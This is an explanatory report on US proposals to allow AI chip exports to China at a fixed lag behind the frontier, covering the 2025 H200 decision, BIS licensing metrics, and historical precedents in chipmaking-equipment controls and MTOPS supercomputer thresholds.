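# Proposals to permit AI chip exports a fixed distance behind the frontier

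## What it means to sell chips behind the frontier

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. Officials, companies and analysts have argued ever since about which chips to restrict. Some would let Chinese customers buy American chips that trail the best ones by a set distance. That distance could be a product generation, a number of months or a percentage of performance, or it could be set so that the chips are only slightly better than what Chinese factories can make.

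In this debate, the frontier is the best chip on sale in the United States at a given time, and the lag is the gap between that chip and the best one a company may export. The best-known example dates from December 2025, when President Trump decided to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 to China. Albergotti (2025) reported in *The biggest fear in the AI race* that ongoing licences would keep approved Chinese buyers about 18 months behind the state of the art. The idea predates AI chips, as American officials spent decades managing technology exports on what they called a sliding scale.

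### The chips

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models, which is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers called matrices. It does thousands of multiplications at once, far more than an ordinary processor. A large training run of the mid-2020s takes on the order of 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers and might sustain 40 percent of that in practice, so a single H100 would need nearly 8,000 years. Fifty thousand working together would need about two months.

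Running a finished model for millions of users also takes many chips, so customers order them by the rack. Nvidia's newest system puts 72 accelerators in a cabinet the size of a large refrigerator. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* that the company now ships more than 1,000 of these racks a month, or about 72,000 accelerators.

Three generations of Nvidia chips matter for export policy: Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. The first Hopper data-centre chip, the H100, reached customers in late 2022. The H200 is a later Hopper chip with the same processor and better memory; Nvidia introduced it in 2023 and began shipping it in 2024, according to Transport Topics' *China Turns Away Nvidia H200 Despite US Export Approval*. Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024 and shipped the first units around the end of that year. Rubin followed in the quarter that ended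 on 25 October 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* had forecast in August. Nvidia confirmed on 17 November that the systems had shipped, and *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that they brought in $20 billion in that first quarter.

In December 2026, then, the frontier is Rubin. The H200 was one generation behind when Trump approved it and is two behind now.

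A gap of one chip generation is hard to convert into months. Curry (2025), in *US Poised to Loosen Nvidia Chip Export Limits to China*, put the H200 around 18 months behind Blackwell's B200, but the two shipped less than a year apart because the H200 came late in its generation. The H100, from the same generation as the H200, shipped about two years before the B200.

### How licensing works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and issues licences. It keeps a list of controlled goods, described by technical parameters. A company that wants to export a chip first checks it against those parameters, then considers the destination and the buyer.

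CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, used the H100 to illustrate the 2023 version of the rules. BIS would probably refuse a licence to ship an H100 to China. It would probably grant a licence to ship one to a French cloud company's subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, but not to an Alibaba subsidiary there, because Alibaba has its headquarters in China. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American equipment. Without that provision, they would not cover most of Nvidia's output, which TSMC makes in Taiwan.

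The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviews licence applications under different standards depending on the chip, the destination and the buyer. Under a presumption of approval, which covered cases like the French subsidiary in Saudi Arabia, it grants the licence unless there is a strong reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application with other agencies and may still refuse. The H200 decision took legal effect through BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved exports to China of the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to a list of conditions. Every sale still needs a licence, so the change gave nobody a right to sell, and the government can also limit how many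 chips are exported.

BIS changed which countries face licence requirements again on 19 November 2026. It restored earlier requirements for countries that raise security, missile-technology or arms-embargo concerns and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for American-owned buyers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same rule requires a licence for chips bound for data centres anywhere in the world that rent out significant computing power to Chinese companies. This was meant to bring remote access further into line with the controls on physical shipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

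### Four specifications

Regulators describe a chip mainly by four numbers.

**Total processing performance (TPP)** measures speed. To find it, an engineer takes the number of operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, and multiplies by the bit length of the numbers involved. If the chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The H100 and the H200 share a processor that does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

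1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832

With 16-bit numbers the processor runs at half the speed it reaches with 8-bit numbers, but each number is twice as long, so speed multiplied by bit length is the same. Multiplying by bit length prevents a designer from getting a higher figure by quoting the speed on shorter, less precise numbers.

BIS adopted TPP in October 2023 in place of a similar measure, after exporters objected that the industry had no consistent definition of "operations", as the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) acknowledged. TPP measures a chip's speed on dense matrices, where the chip does every multiplication. Marketing figures often assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros and can double the speed. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025) listed the H200 at 3,958 trillion operations per second, exactly twice the dense figure, and so found it 13 times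 as fast as the H20, an earlier chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. But the H20's figure in that comparison, 296, is dense. Using dense figures for both chips, the ratio is about 6.7, close to the "6x" that a critic of the sale gave to the German broadcaster DW.

TPP is also the measure of rented computing power in the November 2026 rule. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or roughly 758 H200s, in one data centre or a linked group of them.

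**Performance density** is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres, excluding the memory stacked beside it. The H100 has 814 square millimetres of processing silicon, so its density is about 19.4. Density is a rough proxy for how modern a chip is. BIS introduced the measure because buyers might make up for weaker chips by ordering more of them. Under the 2023 rules, a data-centre chip needs a full licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. Older, bulkier chips with a TPP below 4,800 can therefore avoid the full requirement if their density is low enough.

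**Memory bandwidth** is how fast data can move between the chip and its memory, in gigabytes per second. It often affects how fast a chip runs a model more than TPP does, because the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new piece of text. The H100 moves about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can read a 70-gigabyte model about 48 times a second. The H200 moves 4,800 gigabytes per second and can read the same model about 69 times. For a single user, the H200 could produce text over 40 percent faster, even though the two chips have the same TPP.

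**Interconnect** bandwidth is the total rate at which a chip sends and receives data over its links to other hardware. Chips that share a training job must keep exchanging partial results, so slow links leave them idle. The first controls, in October 2022, included an interconnect limit. Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed under it, and BIS dropped the limit in 2023.

All four numbers apply to one chip, or at most one circuit board, because BIS counts chips on a shared board together. None of them measures how many chips a customer buys.

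### Three kinds of limit

Keeping China "a generation behind" can mean different rules. A fixed ceiling is an absolute number that stays the same until someone rewrites it. A US-pegged limit moves with the best American chip, while a China-pegged limit moves with the best chip that China can make in quantity.

The easiest way to tell the rules apart is to compare what each allows when Nvidia releases a chip twice as fast and Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, releases nothing. Suppose the best American chip has a TPP of 40,000 and Huawei's best has 12,000. (The Huawei figure is close to the real one. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) puts the H200's processing power about 32 percent above that of Huawei's 910C.) The table shows the highest TPP that an American company could export under each rule, both in this case and in the reverse case.

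| Rule | At the start | Nvidia doubles, Huawei releases nothing | Huawei doubles, Nvidia releases nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ceiling at 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| US-pegged, at half the best US chip | 20,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| China-pegged, at 10 percent above the best Chinese chip | 13,200 | 13,200 | 26,400 |

When Nvidia doubles the speed of its best chip, Chinese buyers can still import only what they could before under either the fixed ceiling or the China-pegged limit, so they fall further behind the frontier. Under the US-pegged limit they stay at half the frontier, but the chip they can import is now more than three times as fast as anything Huawei makes, even though China's own chips have not improved. AI Frontiers objects to US-pegged limits for this reason and would match exports to China's own widely available chips. A US-pegged limit counted in months also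 rises with Nvidia's progress, but after a delay. The new chip does not change what can be exported on the day of its release, and 18 months later it can itself be exported.

Huawei's new chip, at 24,000, outperforms anything an American company may sell under the fixed ceiling, so the ceiling no longer does much to protect a lead and mostly makes American companies lose customers. The China-pegged limit rises in response to the new chip, which lets American companies compete.

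The H200 decision shows how easily a fixed limit can be confused with a US-pegged one. Officials described a lag of 18 months, which sounds like a limit that moves with the US frontier. But the rule BIS published a month later sets fixed ceilings, requiring a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and these did not change when Rubin arrived.

### What each side wants

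Supporters of selling chips behind the frontier hope to earn revenue, keep customers loyal and preserve the American lead. TechInsights estimated unconstrained Chinese demand for the H200 at $40 billion to $50 billion, and Trump said that a quarter of the revenue would go to the US government, as the Council on Foreign Relations noted. Revenue also helps pay for research on the next generation of chips. Developers who build on Nvidia hardware write for CUDA, Nvidia's software, so they would have to redo work to switch to Huawei. White House officials told Albergotti that they saw the sales as a way to slow Huawei down. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, said that H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", in a statement quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Supporters also argue that American companies keep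 the best hardware because the exported chips are older. Much of this depends on China's willingness to buy. Within days of the announcement, David Sacks, the White House adviser who had backed the policy, said that China was "rejecting our chips", according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

Opponents doubt that the existence of a better chip makes an older one harmless. AI Frontiers points out that many of the world's largest AI supercomputers still run on H200s. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million of these chips by April 2026. The United States then had roughly ten times as much total AI computing power as China, and sales on that scale would shrink that advantage. The chips could serve military and intelligence work as well as commerce. Albergotti found that executives at American AI companies worried that Chinese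 firms might use the chips to undercut them in other countries. Opponents also reject the premise that Huawei is about to take the market. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* compared Nvidia's and Huawei's chips and likely output and concluded that Huawei was falling further behind. If so, Washington would be giving up an advantage to head off a rival that the existing controls were already holding back.

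Much of this disagreement concerns three practical questions that have arisen under every version of the policy since the 1990s. The first is how regulators should measure the distance, since two chips with the same total processing performance (TPP) can differ by 40 percent in memory bandwidth. The second is whether a lag in quality still matters once a buyer has accumulated enough older chips. The third is who sets the limit, keeps it current and catches violators.

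## Chipmaking equipment kept two generations behind

An early US attempt to keep China a fixed distance behind involved chipmaking equipment. Around 2000, officials licensed exports of this equipment to China with the aim of keeping Chinese factories at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the state of the art. Computers had separate export thresholds at the time.

A chip factory builds circuits on thin discs of silicon, called wafers, in about 250 steps. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto the wafer. Other machines lay down thin films or etch them away. American companies needed a licence to ship most of the advanced machines to China, and a licence could set a minimum size for features on the chips made with them.

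Most of the evidence for the two-generation practice comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO), the investigative arm of Congress. For its report *Export Controls* (2002), GAO interviewed more than 170 people in government, industry and universities, visited factories in China and analysed the Commerce Department's licensing data. In March 2001 two senior officials, one at Commerce and one at Defense, told the investigators of an unwritten aim to keep China two generations behind in chipmaking equipment. The investigators concluded that it was not working. China had been seven to ten years behind in 1986 and was two years behind or less by the time of the report.

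### How GAO counted generations

Chipmakers measured progress by feature size, the size of the components on a chip, which they gave in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). GAO counted each reduction of about 28 percent as one generation. Multiplying by 0.72 gives the industry's actual steps:

0.35 → 0.25 → 0.18 → 0.13

Each generation shrinks components to about 0.72 times their previous length and width, so a circuit takes up about 52 percent of its previous area. A factory that moves up one generation can fit roughly twice as many components on the same piece of silicon.

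Under the same definition, the number of generations between two feature sizes is the logarithm of the ratio of the larger to the smaller, divided by the logarithm of 1/0.72. The table shows the results for the five pairs of figures that GAO published for 1986 to 2002.

| | China's best (microns) | Best in the US (microns) | Gap in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 4.9 |
| Second pair | 3.00 | 0.35 | 6.5 |
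| Third pair | 0.80 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| Fourth pair | 0.35 | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| 2002 (estimate) | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.0 |

The gap first widened and then closed quickly. At the fourth pair it was exactly where officials wanted it, but it went on shrinking.

These figures are uncertain. Experts told GAO that engineers could tune equipment designed for 0.25 to 0.18 microns to make features of 0.18 to 0.13 microns, though more of the chips would be defective. Sources also disagreed about where the frontier was. The industry put the state of the art in 2001 at 0.13 microns, while an expert at the Naval Research Laboratory put it at 0.18, which would mean that China's best factories had already caught up. The Defense Department thought China was further behind and cited a study by the RAND Corporation. GAO replied that the study relied on data from 1997, whereas its own data came from the factories in 2001.

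### Why the lag did not hold

Chinese factories could buy chipmaking equipment from other countries. The United States belonged to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which 33 countries coordinated controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. According to GAO, it was the only member concerned about China's purchases of such equipment. The Cold War body that Wassenaar replaced had required unanimous consent for a member to make an exception for a listed item, but Wassenaar members had no veto, and one could make a sale that another had refused.

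Two American companies lost sales to European competitors because of US export licensing. In May 1998 the Commerce Department refused to let Emcore, of New Jersey, sell a Chinese research institute a machine for making specialised semiconductors, some of which are used in missiles and satellites. The institute bought a similar machine from Aixtron in Germany. In 2001 ETEC, a Californian company, was waiting for permission to sell a machine for products with 0.35-micron features to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a new chipmaker in Shanghai. SMIC grew tired of the delay and bought from Micronic in Sweden. The department later let ETEC sell SMIC a better machine, for 0.25-micron features.

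American officials also approved most sales, so foreign competition is only part of the explanation. From 1997 to 2000 they approved about 65 percent of applications to export chipmaking equipment to China and returned another 26 percent without a decision. Measured by dollar value, they denied only 0.4 percent. GAO found that American companies, like European and Japanese ones, had shipped equipment that let Chinese factories come within two generations of the frontier. Officials attached conditions to the licences, but in five years the US government had not checked any of this equipment in China to see whether buyers were complying.

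Officials also lacked studies that might have helped them judge whether the practice made sense. Commerce could have studied foreign availability, meaning whether buyers can get comparable goods in sufficient quantity elsewhere, but it had not completed such a study for chipmaking equipment since 1987. Industry had stopped requesting them because the last attempt took several years and was out of date when it appeared. A Defense Department directive called for an annual assessment of the total effect of technology transfers on American security, but neither department had made one for chipmaking technology going to China.

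Because of these gaps in the analysis, officials who refused a licence could not say whether they were delaying a Chinese factory or handing a sale to Aixtron. The missing study of cumulative effects seems the more serious gap. GAO agreed with the State Department that no single machine would make a significant contribution to China's military, but said it was concerned about their combined effect. Officials who judge applications one at a time can approve every machine in a modern factory without deciding whether China should have the factory.

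It is also unclear how much protection a two-generation lag would have provided. The F-22, then the Air Force's newest fighter, relied on an Intel processor with 0.8-micron features, at least four generations behind what GAO said China could make. A limit tied to the commercial frontier had little to do with the chips that weapons used. However, defense experts cautioned that China had trouble turning good components into reliable weapons.

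### Whether there was a policy at all

Commerce, Defense and State all denied that the United States had a goal of keeping China two generations behind. Under the actual policy, set out in the export regulations, officials were to approve most applications for China, consider each one individually, and review at length or deny anything that would contribute directly and significantly to areas such as electronic warfare or air superiority. Commerce said none of its policy-level officials had told the investigators otherwise.

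GAO answered that the under secretary in charge of export controls had described the practice on 1 March 2001 and confirmed it in January 2002, after leaving office. The chairman of an industry advisory committee had also confirmed it. Commerce had contradicted itself by acknowledging in its written comments that it limited "certain exports" of chipmaking equipment to two generations behind. The president of the Semiconductor Industry Association also spoke of the two-generation objective at a hearing that January, and complained that it was not being met while the controls still hampered American suppliers.

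The two accounts conflict less than either side suggested, because two generations was probably a rule of thumb that officials applied in some cases and never a formal goal. An unwritten rule of thumb was hard for companies to plan around and for anyone to hold officials to. GAO asked the departments to do the analysis first and then choose a criterion, and it did not defend the two-generation figure.

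### From 2002 to the end of the sliding scale

Six years later the gap was still about one generation, or one to two years. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) found that SMIC could make chips with 65-nanometre features (0.065 microns), while American companies were at 45 nanometres. SMIC had just licensed 45-nanometre technology from IBM. But these were China's best factories, and an industry estimate for 2006 put 82 percent of the country's capacity four to seven generations behind. Chinese companies were also buying second-hand machines, which did not improve their most advanced production but let them make more of the older chips that military systems generally use.

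Intel's factory in the Chinese city of Dalian gives some idea of how a moving limit worked in practice. The Register (2007) reported in March that Intel had a licence to make 90-nanometre chips there, when it was already making 65-nanometre chips elsewhere. By February 2008 the US government had approved 65 nanometres, according to Marbridge Consulting's *Intel Dalian Greenlighted for Use of 65-nm Process* (2008), and Intel's best process was 45. IT World Canada reported that the factory opened at 65. The Register had expected Intel to reach 32 nanometres by then. On that timetable, the technology was one generation behind when it was approved and two behind when the factory opened. An official who wants a two-generation lag therefore has to decide whether to measure it at approval or at opening.

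Meanwhile, the US government was paying more attention to who bought the equipment. From June 2007 a new programme let selected Chinese companies receive some controlled tools without individual licences. The Commerce Department was using information from industry and the public to judge foreign availability, and GAO accepted this as a substitute for formal studies. Nobody had yet assessed the cumulative effect of the exports, and in July 2008 the Defense Department dropped the requirement to do so every year.

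Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, rejected this approach in a speech on 16 September 2022, which the White House published. He said that the United States had followed a "sliding scale", under which it needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but that it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He wanted the larger lead because these chips are foundational. Advances in computing were producing discoveries in nearly every scientific field and driving military modernisation, so a country that leads in chips gains an advantage in much else. He also cited the controls on Russia after its invasion of Ukraine as proof that export controls could weaken a rival's forces as well as deny it technology.

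Sullivan based his argument on how much a lead in chips was worth, not on any failure of the older policy, although GAO had supplied evidence that it had failed. The first broad controls on AI chips followed three weeks later, together with new controls on chipmaking tools. *Back to the Future*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, calls the new strategy "freeze-in-place" because Chinese buyers would stay at a given level of technology while American companies moved on.

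William Reinsch, a trade specialist at the think tank CSIS, objected within days. In *Schrödinger’s Cat Emerges from the Bag*, he wrote that Sullivan had ignored the cost to American technology companies, which rely on export revenue and which the government was counting on for future innovation. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) later took Sullivan's side, arguing that merely innovating faster and staying "a generation or two ahead" would fail against a country that subsidised its industries on China's scale and was stealing technology.

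### Thompson's defence of the older approach

When Trump approved the H200 in December 2025, the technology analyst Ben Thompson welcomed the decision on Stratechery as "a return to longstanding U.S. policy". Albergotti quoted the argument at length. Thompson wrote that the sliding scale was meant to keep the United States dominant at the leading edge without encouraging other countries to develop replacements. He argued that a successful replacement would threaten national security and take away the revenue that pays for American research. Thompson called the 2025 controls a "messy middle" in which Huawei could still build systems that could train large language models, if inefficiently, while Nvidia lost sales and everyone in China had a reason to stop depending on it.

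Thompson is right that there was a precedent, but it is a poor one for keeping China two generations behind. James Lewis, himself a critic of strict controls, wrote in CEPA's *H200* that the United States had hoped for decades to keep China two generations behind "but without success". The record better supports the claim about dependence. In 2006, after years of fairly permissive licensing, Chinese chipmakers still spent about 97 percent of their equipment budgets on foreign machines, according to GAO. The gap was only one generation, but an American official could have considered that dependence a success.

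But China wanted to end that dependence well before 2022. GAO traced China's push to acquire chip technology to the five-year plan that began in 1991, and self-sufficiency was already a stated goal in 2002. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls on the U.S. and Chinese Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Industries* found that reducing reliance on foreign toolmakers was official policy before the first Trump administration tightened controls in April 2018. Rhodium Group accepts that the 2022 controls greatly accelerated this drive, which supports Thompson's account of the incentives. But it doubts that relaxing the controls would undo the effect, because Chinese companies now expect that Washington could cut them off again.

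Some evidence suggests that the stricter approach did more to widen the gap. In January 2024 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, said China was ten years behind in chip manufacturing and credited export restrictions, according to PC Gamer's *I think this is a 10-year gap* (2024). This is one executive's estimate, and he did not use GAO's method.

### Tools and chips

A tool is more dangerous to sell than a chip because it keeps producing chips. In 2002 SMIC planned to process 45,000 wafers a month. The buyer may also get more out of a machine than the seller intended. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) says SMIC and Huawei have acquired older lithography machines and repurposed them for advanced chips, much as engineers were stretching the capabilities of their equipment in 2001. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Export Control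 Loopholes*, some of these machines entered China with permission to make only older kinds of chip, then went into storage or onto more advanced production lines.

A buyer cannot use an H200 to make more H200s or upgrade it into a Blackwell, and it falls further behind the frontier every year. If officials approve the wrong chip, they can halt further sales, which limits the damage to chips already delivered. A lag policy is therefore more promising for chips than it was for tools. The protection is only partial, because a buyer can still use many chips together, and a model trained on them can remain useful after the hardware is obsolete. GAO's complaint that nobody had added up the exports therefore applies to chips too.

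The other big difference is who else is selling. In 2002 Japanese and European companies offered equipment as good as America's. Today the main alternative to Nvidia in China is Huawei, whose chips all depend on imported lithography machines, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out. Washington and its allies can therefore influence how good Huawei's chips are. The allies are also more willing to help than they used to be. The Biden administration negotiated its controls with the main supplier countries, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), although McGuire (2025) told Congress that gaps remained between American and allied rules.

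Rhodium Group expected the Trump administration to let the limit on chips rise while keeping the controls on chipmaking tools in place. Selling Huawei's suppliers better tools would help Huawei make better chips, which would defeat the purpose of selling Nvidia's chips to slow Huawei down. But Rhodium also warned that letting the limit rise as China's own chips improve would give Beijing an extra reason to subsidise Huawei, since each advance would push Washington to allow better American chips.

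In July 2014 an American trade association told the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that a Chinese company was making etching machines comparable to American machines under export control. Officials visited the manufacturer and a factory that was using one of its machines. In a Federal Register notice (2015), BIS agreed that China could get enough of these machines at home to make the American control ineffective. Three months later, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made the American machines eligible for a licence exception for civilian customers. American toolmakers could again compete with Chinese ones for sales to Chinese factories.

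## Supercomputer thresholds that rose with the market

The United States used published performance limits to control exports of fast computers. From 1991 the Commerce Department rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. American companies needed a licence to sell a machine above a set rating to certain countries. Each limit was fixed, but presidents kept raising it as ordinary computers became faster. They revised it seven times between 1993 and 2002, and it rose nearly a thousandfold, according to GAO.

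Like total processing performance (TPP) today, an MTOPS rating was a theoretical peak that engineers calculated from a machine's design. It gave a rough idea of raw speed but did not show how quickly the machine would run a particular program.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Companies could sell computers of any speed to tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan. They needed a licence to sell computers above 10,000 MTOPS to tier 2, which included South Korea and much of Latin America and Africa. Tier 3 held about 50 countries that worried officials more, among them China, Russia, India and Israel. The rules essentially prohibited sales to tier 4 countries, such as Iran and Iraq.

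The tier 3 limit at first depended on the buyer. A civilian customer in China could buy a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but a military customer could buy one of only up to 2,000. Companies had to work out whether a customer was civilian or military, and some officials and industry representatives told GAO that companies lacked the information to do so in China. The administration dropped the distinction in 2000.

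The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in China. Its dates and figures come from *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a Congressional Research Service report.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Multiple of previous limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 1.8 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 1.6 |
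| August 2000 | 28,000 | 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The last supercomputer threshold was 974 times the first. Five of the seven increases came in the 30 months from July 1999, when the threshold rose 27-fold, doubling about every six months.

### A lag that nobody chose

Officials generally raised the limit because they thought computers below the new level had become too common to control. For the 1996 change they relied heavily on a Stanford University study that the Commerce and Defense Departments had commissioned. The researchers argued that a computer becomes uncontrollable about two years after it goes on open sale. By then the first buyers are replacing their machines, and the manufacturer may not know where the old ones go. The researchers thought computers rated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS had already reached this point and those up to 7,000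 would by 1997. The administration set the civilian limit at 7,000.

A rule that allows a computer to be exported after two years on the market imposes a two-year lag, but nobody had established that this lag would protect anything. GAO found no empirical evidence behind the researchers' conclusion that these computers were uncontrollable. The researchers had also been unable to assess how countries such as China might use the computers for military purposes, because the US government did not collect the data systematically. The Defense Department made no threat assessment either because, according to a former official, nobody had asked it to.

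By August 2000 the two-year lag had disappeared. In July 1999 the administration promised to review the limits every six months, and the Bureau of Export Administration (later BIS) repeated the promise in *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000). Officials now relied on industry forecasts of what would be in production within six months. According to GAO, they chose 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 because companies expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 to be widely available early the next year. Chinese customers could therefore buy such a machine without a licence as soon as it came out.

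There was no longer any lag for mass-market computers. More specialised machines remained above the limit, but no one had decided how far behind China should be. How far above the limit these machines were depended on how fast cheap servers were improving, when officials had last revised the rule and how optimistic the industry's forecasts were.

The limit also depended on which computer officials treated as ordinary. In 2000 they used an eight-processor machine averaging about 3,250 MTOPS per processor. For the 2002 increase they used a 32-processor server rated close to 190,000 MTOPS, or about 5,900 per processor. The number of processors quadrupled while the speed of each less than doubled, so most of the increase between the two machines came from treating a bigger computer as ordinary.

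GAO and the Commerce Department also disagreed about what "available" meant. The traditional test was foreign availability, which counts only suppliers outside the United States. In 1998 GAO found that subsidiaries of American companies dominated overseas sales. Two of the three main Japanese competitors said they sold nothing to tier 3 countries. American officials believed that China's own machines reached about 2,500 MTOPS, although China had announced one at 13,000. GAO concluded that tier 3 countries could not readily get computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

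Commerce called foreign availability an outdated Cold War concept and looked at availability worldwide, which included American products. American companies' success in selling a computer was therefore a reason to let them sell it to China, whereas GAO's test would have tied the limit to what foreign companies could supply. GAO told Congress in February 2000 that it could not assess the justification for the July 1999 increase because neither law nor regulation defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable."

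Some experts wanted to tie the limits explicitly to the market. Under an option that Sandia National Laboratory analysed, the Commerce Secretary would determine every six months which American processors had entered mass production and set the limit at a multiple of one processor's rating. A company might first have to sell 100, 500 or more machines, mostly at home, before exporting them to China. Another proposal would have required a licence for any computer fast enough to join the list of the world's 500 most powerful, or its top 250 or 100. Either rule would have given officials a stated distance behind the frontier to defend. An official told GAO that the sales index was flawed because it would not be based on national security interests, but the existing limits had the same flaw and were less predictable.

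### The reports Congress required

The looser rules of 1996 soon led to embarrassing sales. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained 17 American computers, and an IBM subsidiary later pleaded guilty and was fined the maximum of $8.5 million. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military research institute without a licence. The computer went back to the United States in November 1997.

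That month Congress tightened the rules in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 1998. Companies had to notify the Commerce Department before exporting any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If Commerce, Defense, Energy or State objected within ten days, the company needed a licence. The government also had to check these computers after delivery.

The act also required the President to justify any increase in the limits in a report to Congress. The report had to cover at least three matters:

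- how far computers between the old and new limits were available from foreign countries
- all potential military uses of computers in that range
- the effect of those uses on American national security

Unlike some recent bills on AI chips, the act gave Congress no vote on the change. It imposed a 180-day delay, which Congress later shortened to 60 days, but at first the delay applied only to the level at which companies had to notify the government. In October 2000 the licence limit rose to 28,000 immediately, while the notification level had to stay at 12,500 until 26 February 2001. By then the Bureau of Export Administration had already published the next increase, to 85,000, in *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001).

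The reports did not do what Congress had asked. The August 2000 report identified only 22 military uses, while a study sponsored by the Defense and Commerce Departments had listed 172 on computers up to 28,000 MTOPS. Of those, 47 ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the increase released from controls. Defense officials told GAO that their agency lacked the resources to do its own review. GAO found the same gaps in the justification for the January 2001 increase, which acknowledged clustering but did not assess all the military uses or their effect on security.

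### GAO's check of the last increase

President Bush sent Congress his report on the increase from 85,000 to 190,000 on 28 December 2001. The report named ten companies, including Dell, IBM, Hewlett Packard and Unisys, and predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002. When GAO contacted the companies, only Unisys was making one as of May. Some had no plans to build such servers because they saw no software or customers for them.

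The forecast came from the industry. A coalition of computer companies, co-chaired by Unisys's head of government affairs, had asked for a higher limit in an August 2001 letter. Industry representatives told Defense officials that these servers would flood the market and that foreign competitors would take the market if the limit stayed where it was. Commerce looked at manufacturers' websites but did not formally study foreign availability. Its officials said that industry had made its case informally. By contrast, Commerce had rejected companies' claims about chipmaking equipment even when they produced evidence of foreign sales.

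The commercial pressure was also weaker than the industry suggested. In 2001 Commerce received only 16 licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved 15, including six for sales to China. Japan, the other leading exporter, sold no such machines to China, Russia or India that year, according to the Defense Department.

GAO found the other two analyses inadequate as well. The President's report contained little about which military programs could run on computers between 85,000 and 190,000 MTOPS. On security, officials argued that fast computers would be of little or no value to countries without experience using them. But the administration had acknowledged in its 2000 reports that Russia and China had that experience. In 2001 the Energy Department had concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would significantly help China's nuclear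 weapons designers.

GAO also objected that MTOPS was out of date. The rating depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and did not account for the time it took to fetch data from memory or for the links between processors. Experts convened by the Defense Department in 1997 had found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, and they expected the discrepancy to grow.

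The Commerce Department replied that the administration had done a thorough review, with advice from other agencies and an industry panel. It admitted that the market for these servers might not have grown as quickly as expected. But it argued that volume production of the Itanium processor and equipment for linking computers would make the same computing power widely available anyway. It said the 1998 act's "static" criteria did not address this trend, and noted that the act required it to use MTOPS.

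GAO accepted that replacing the measure raised a legal issue, but not that the review had been thorough. Commerce had not documented the market analysis it said it had done, and the law required the missing assessments of military use and security. On the evidence in the report, GAO was right about the procedure. It is harder to tell whether the higher limit did any harm.

Both sides used the same figure to answer that question. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs. GAO concluded that the new limit removed controls on almost everything the American military used. The State Department thought GAO had missed what the figure implied for any continuing controls, since most weapons work could run on uncontrolled machines, if slightly more slowly. McLoughlin and Fergusson likewise cite an often-repeated account that engineers designed the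 F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. Neither department supplied the share of military work that needed between 85,000 and 190,000 MTOPS, which would have been the useful figure.

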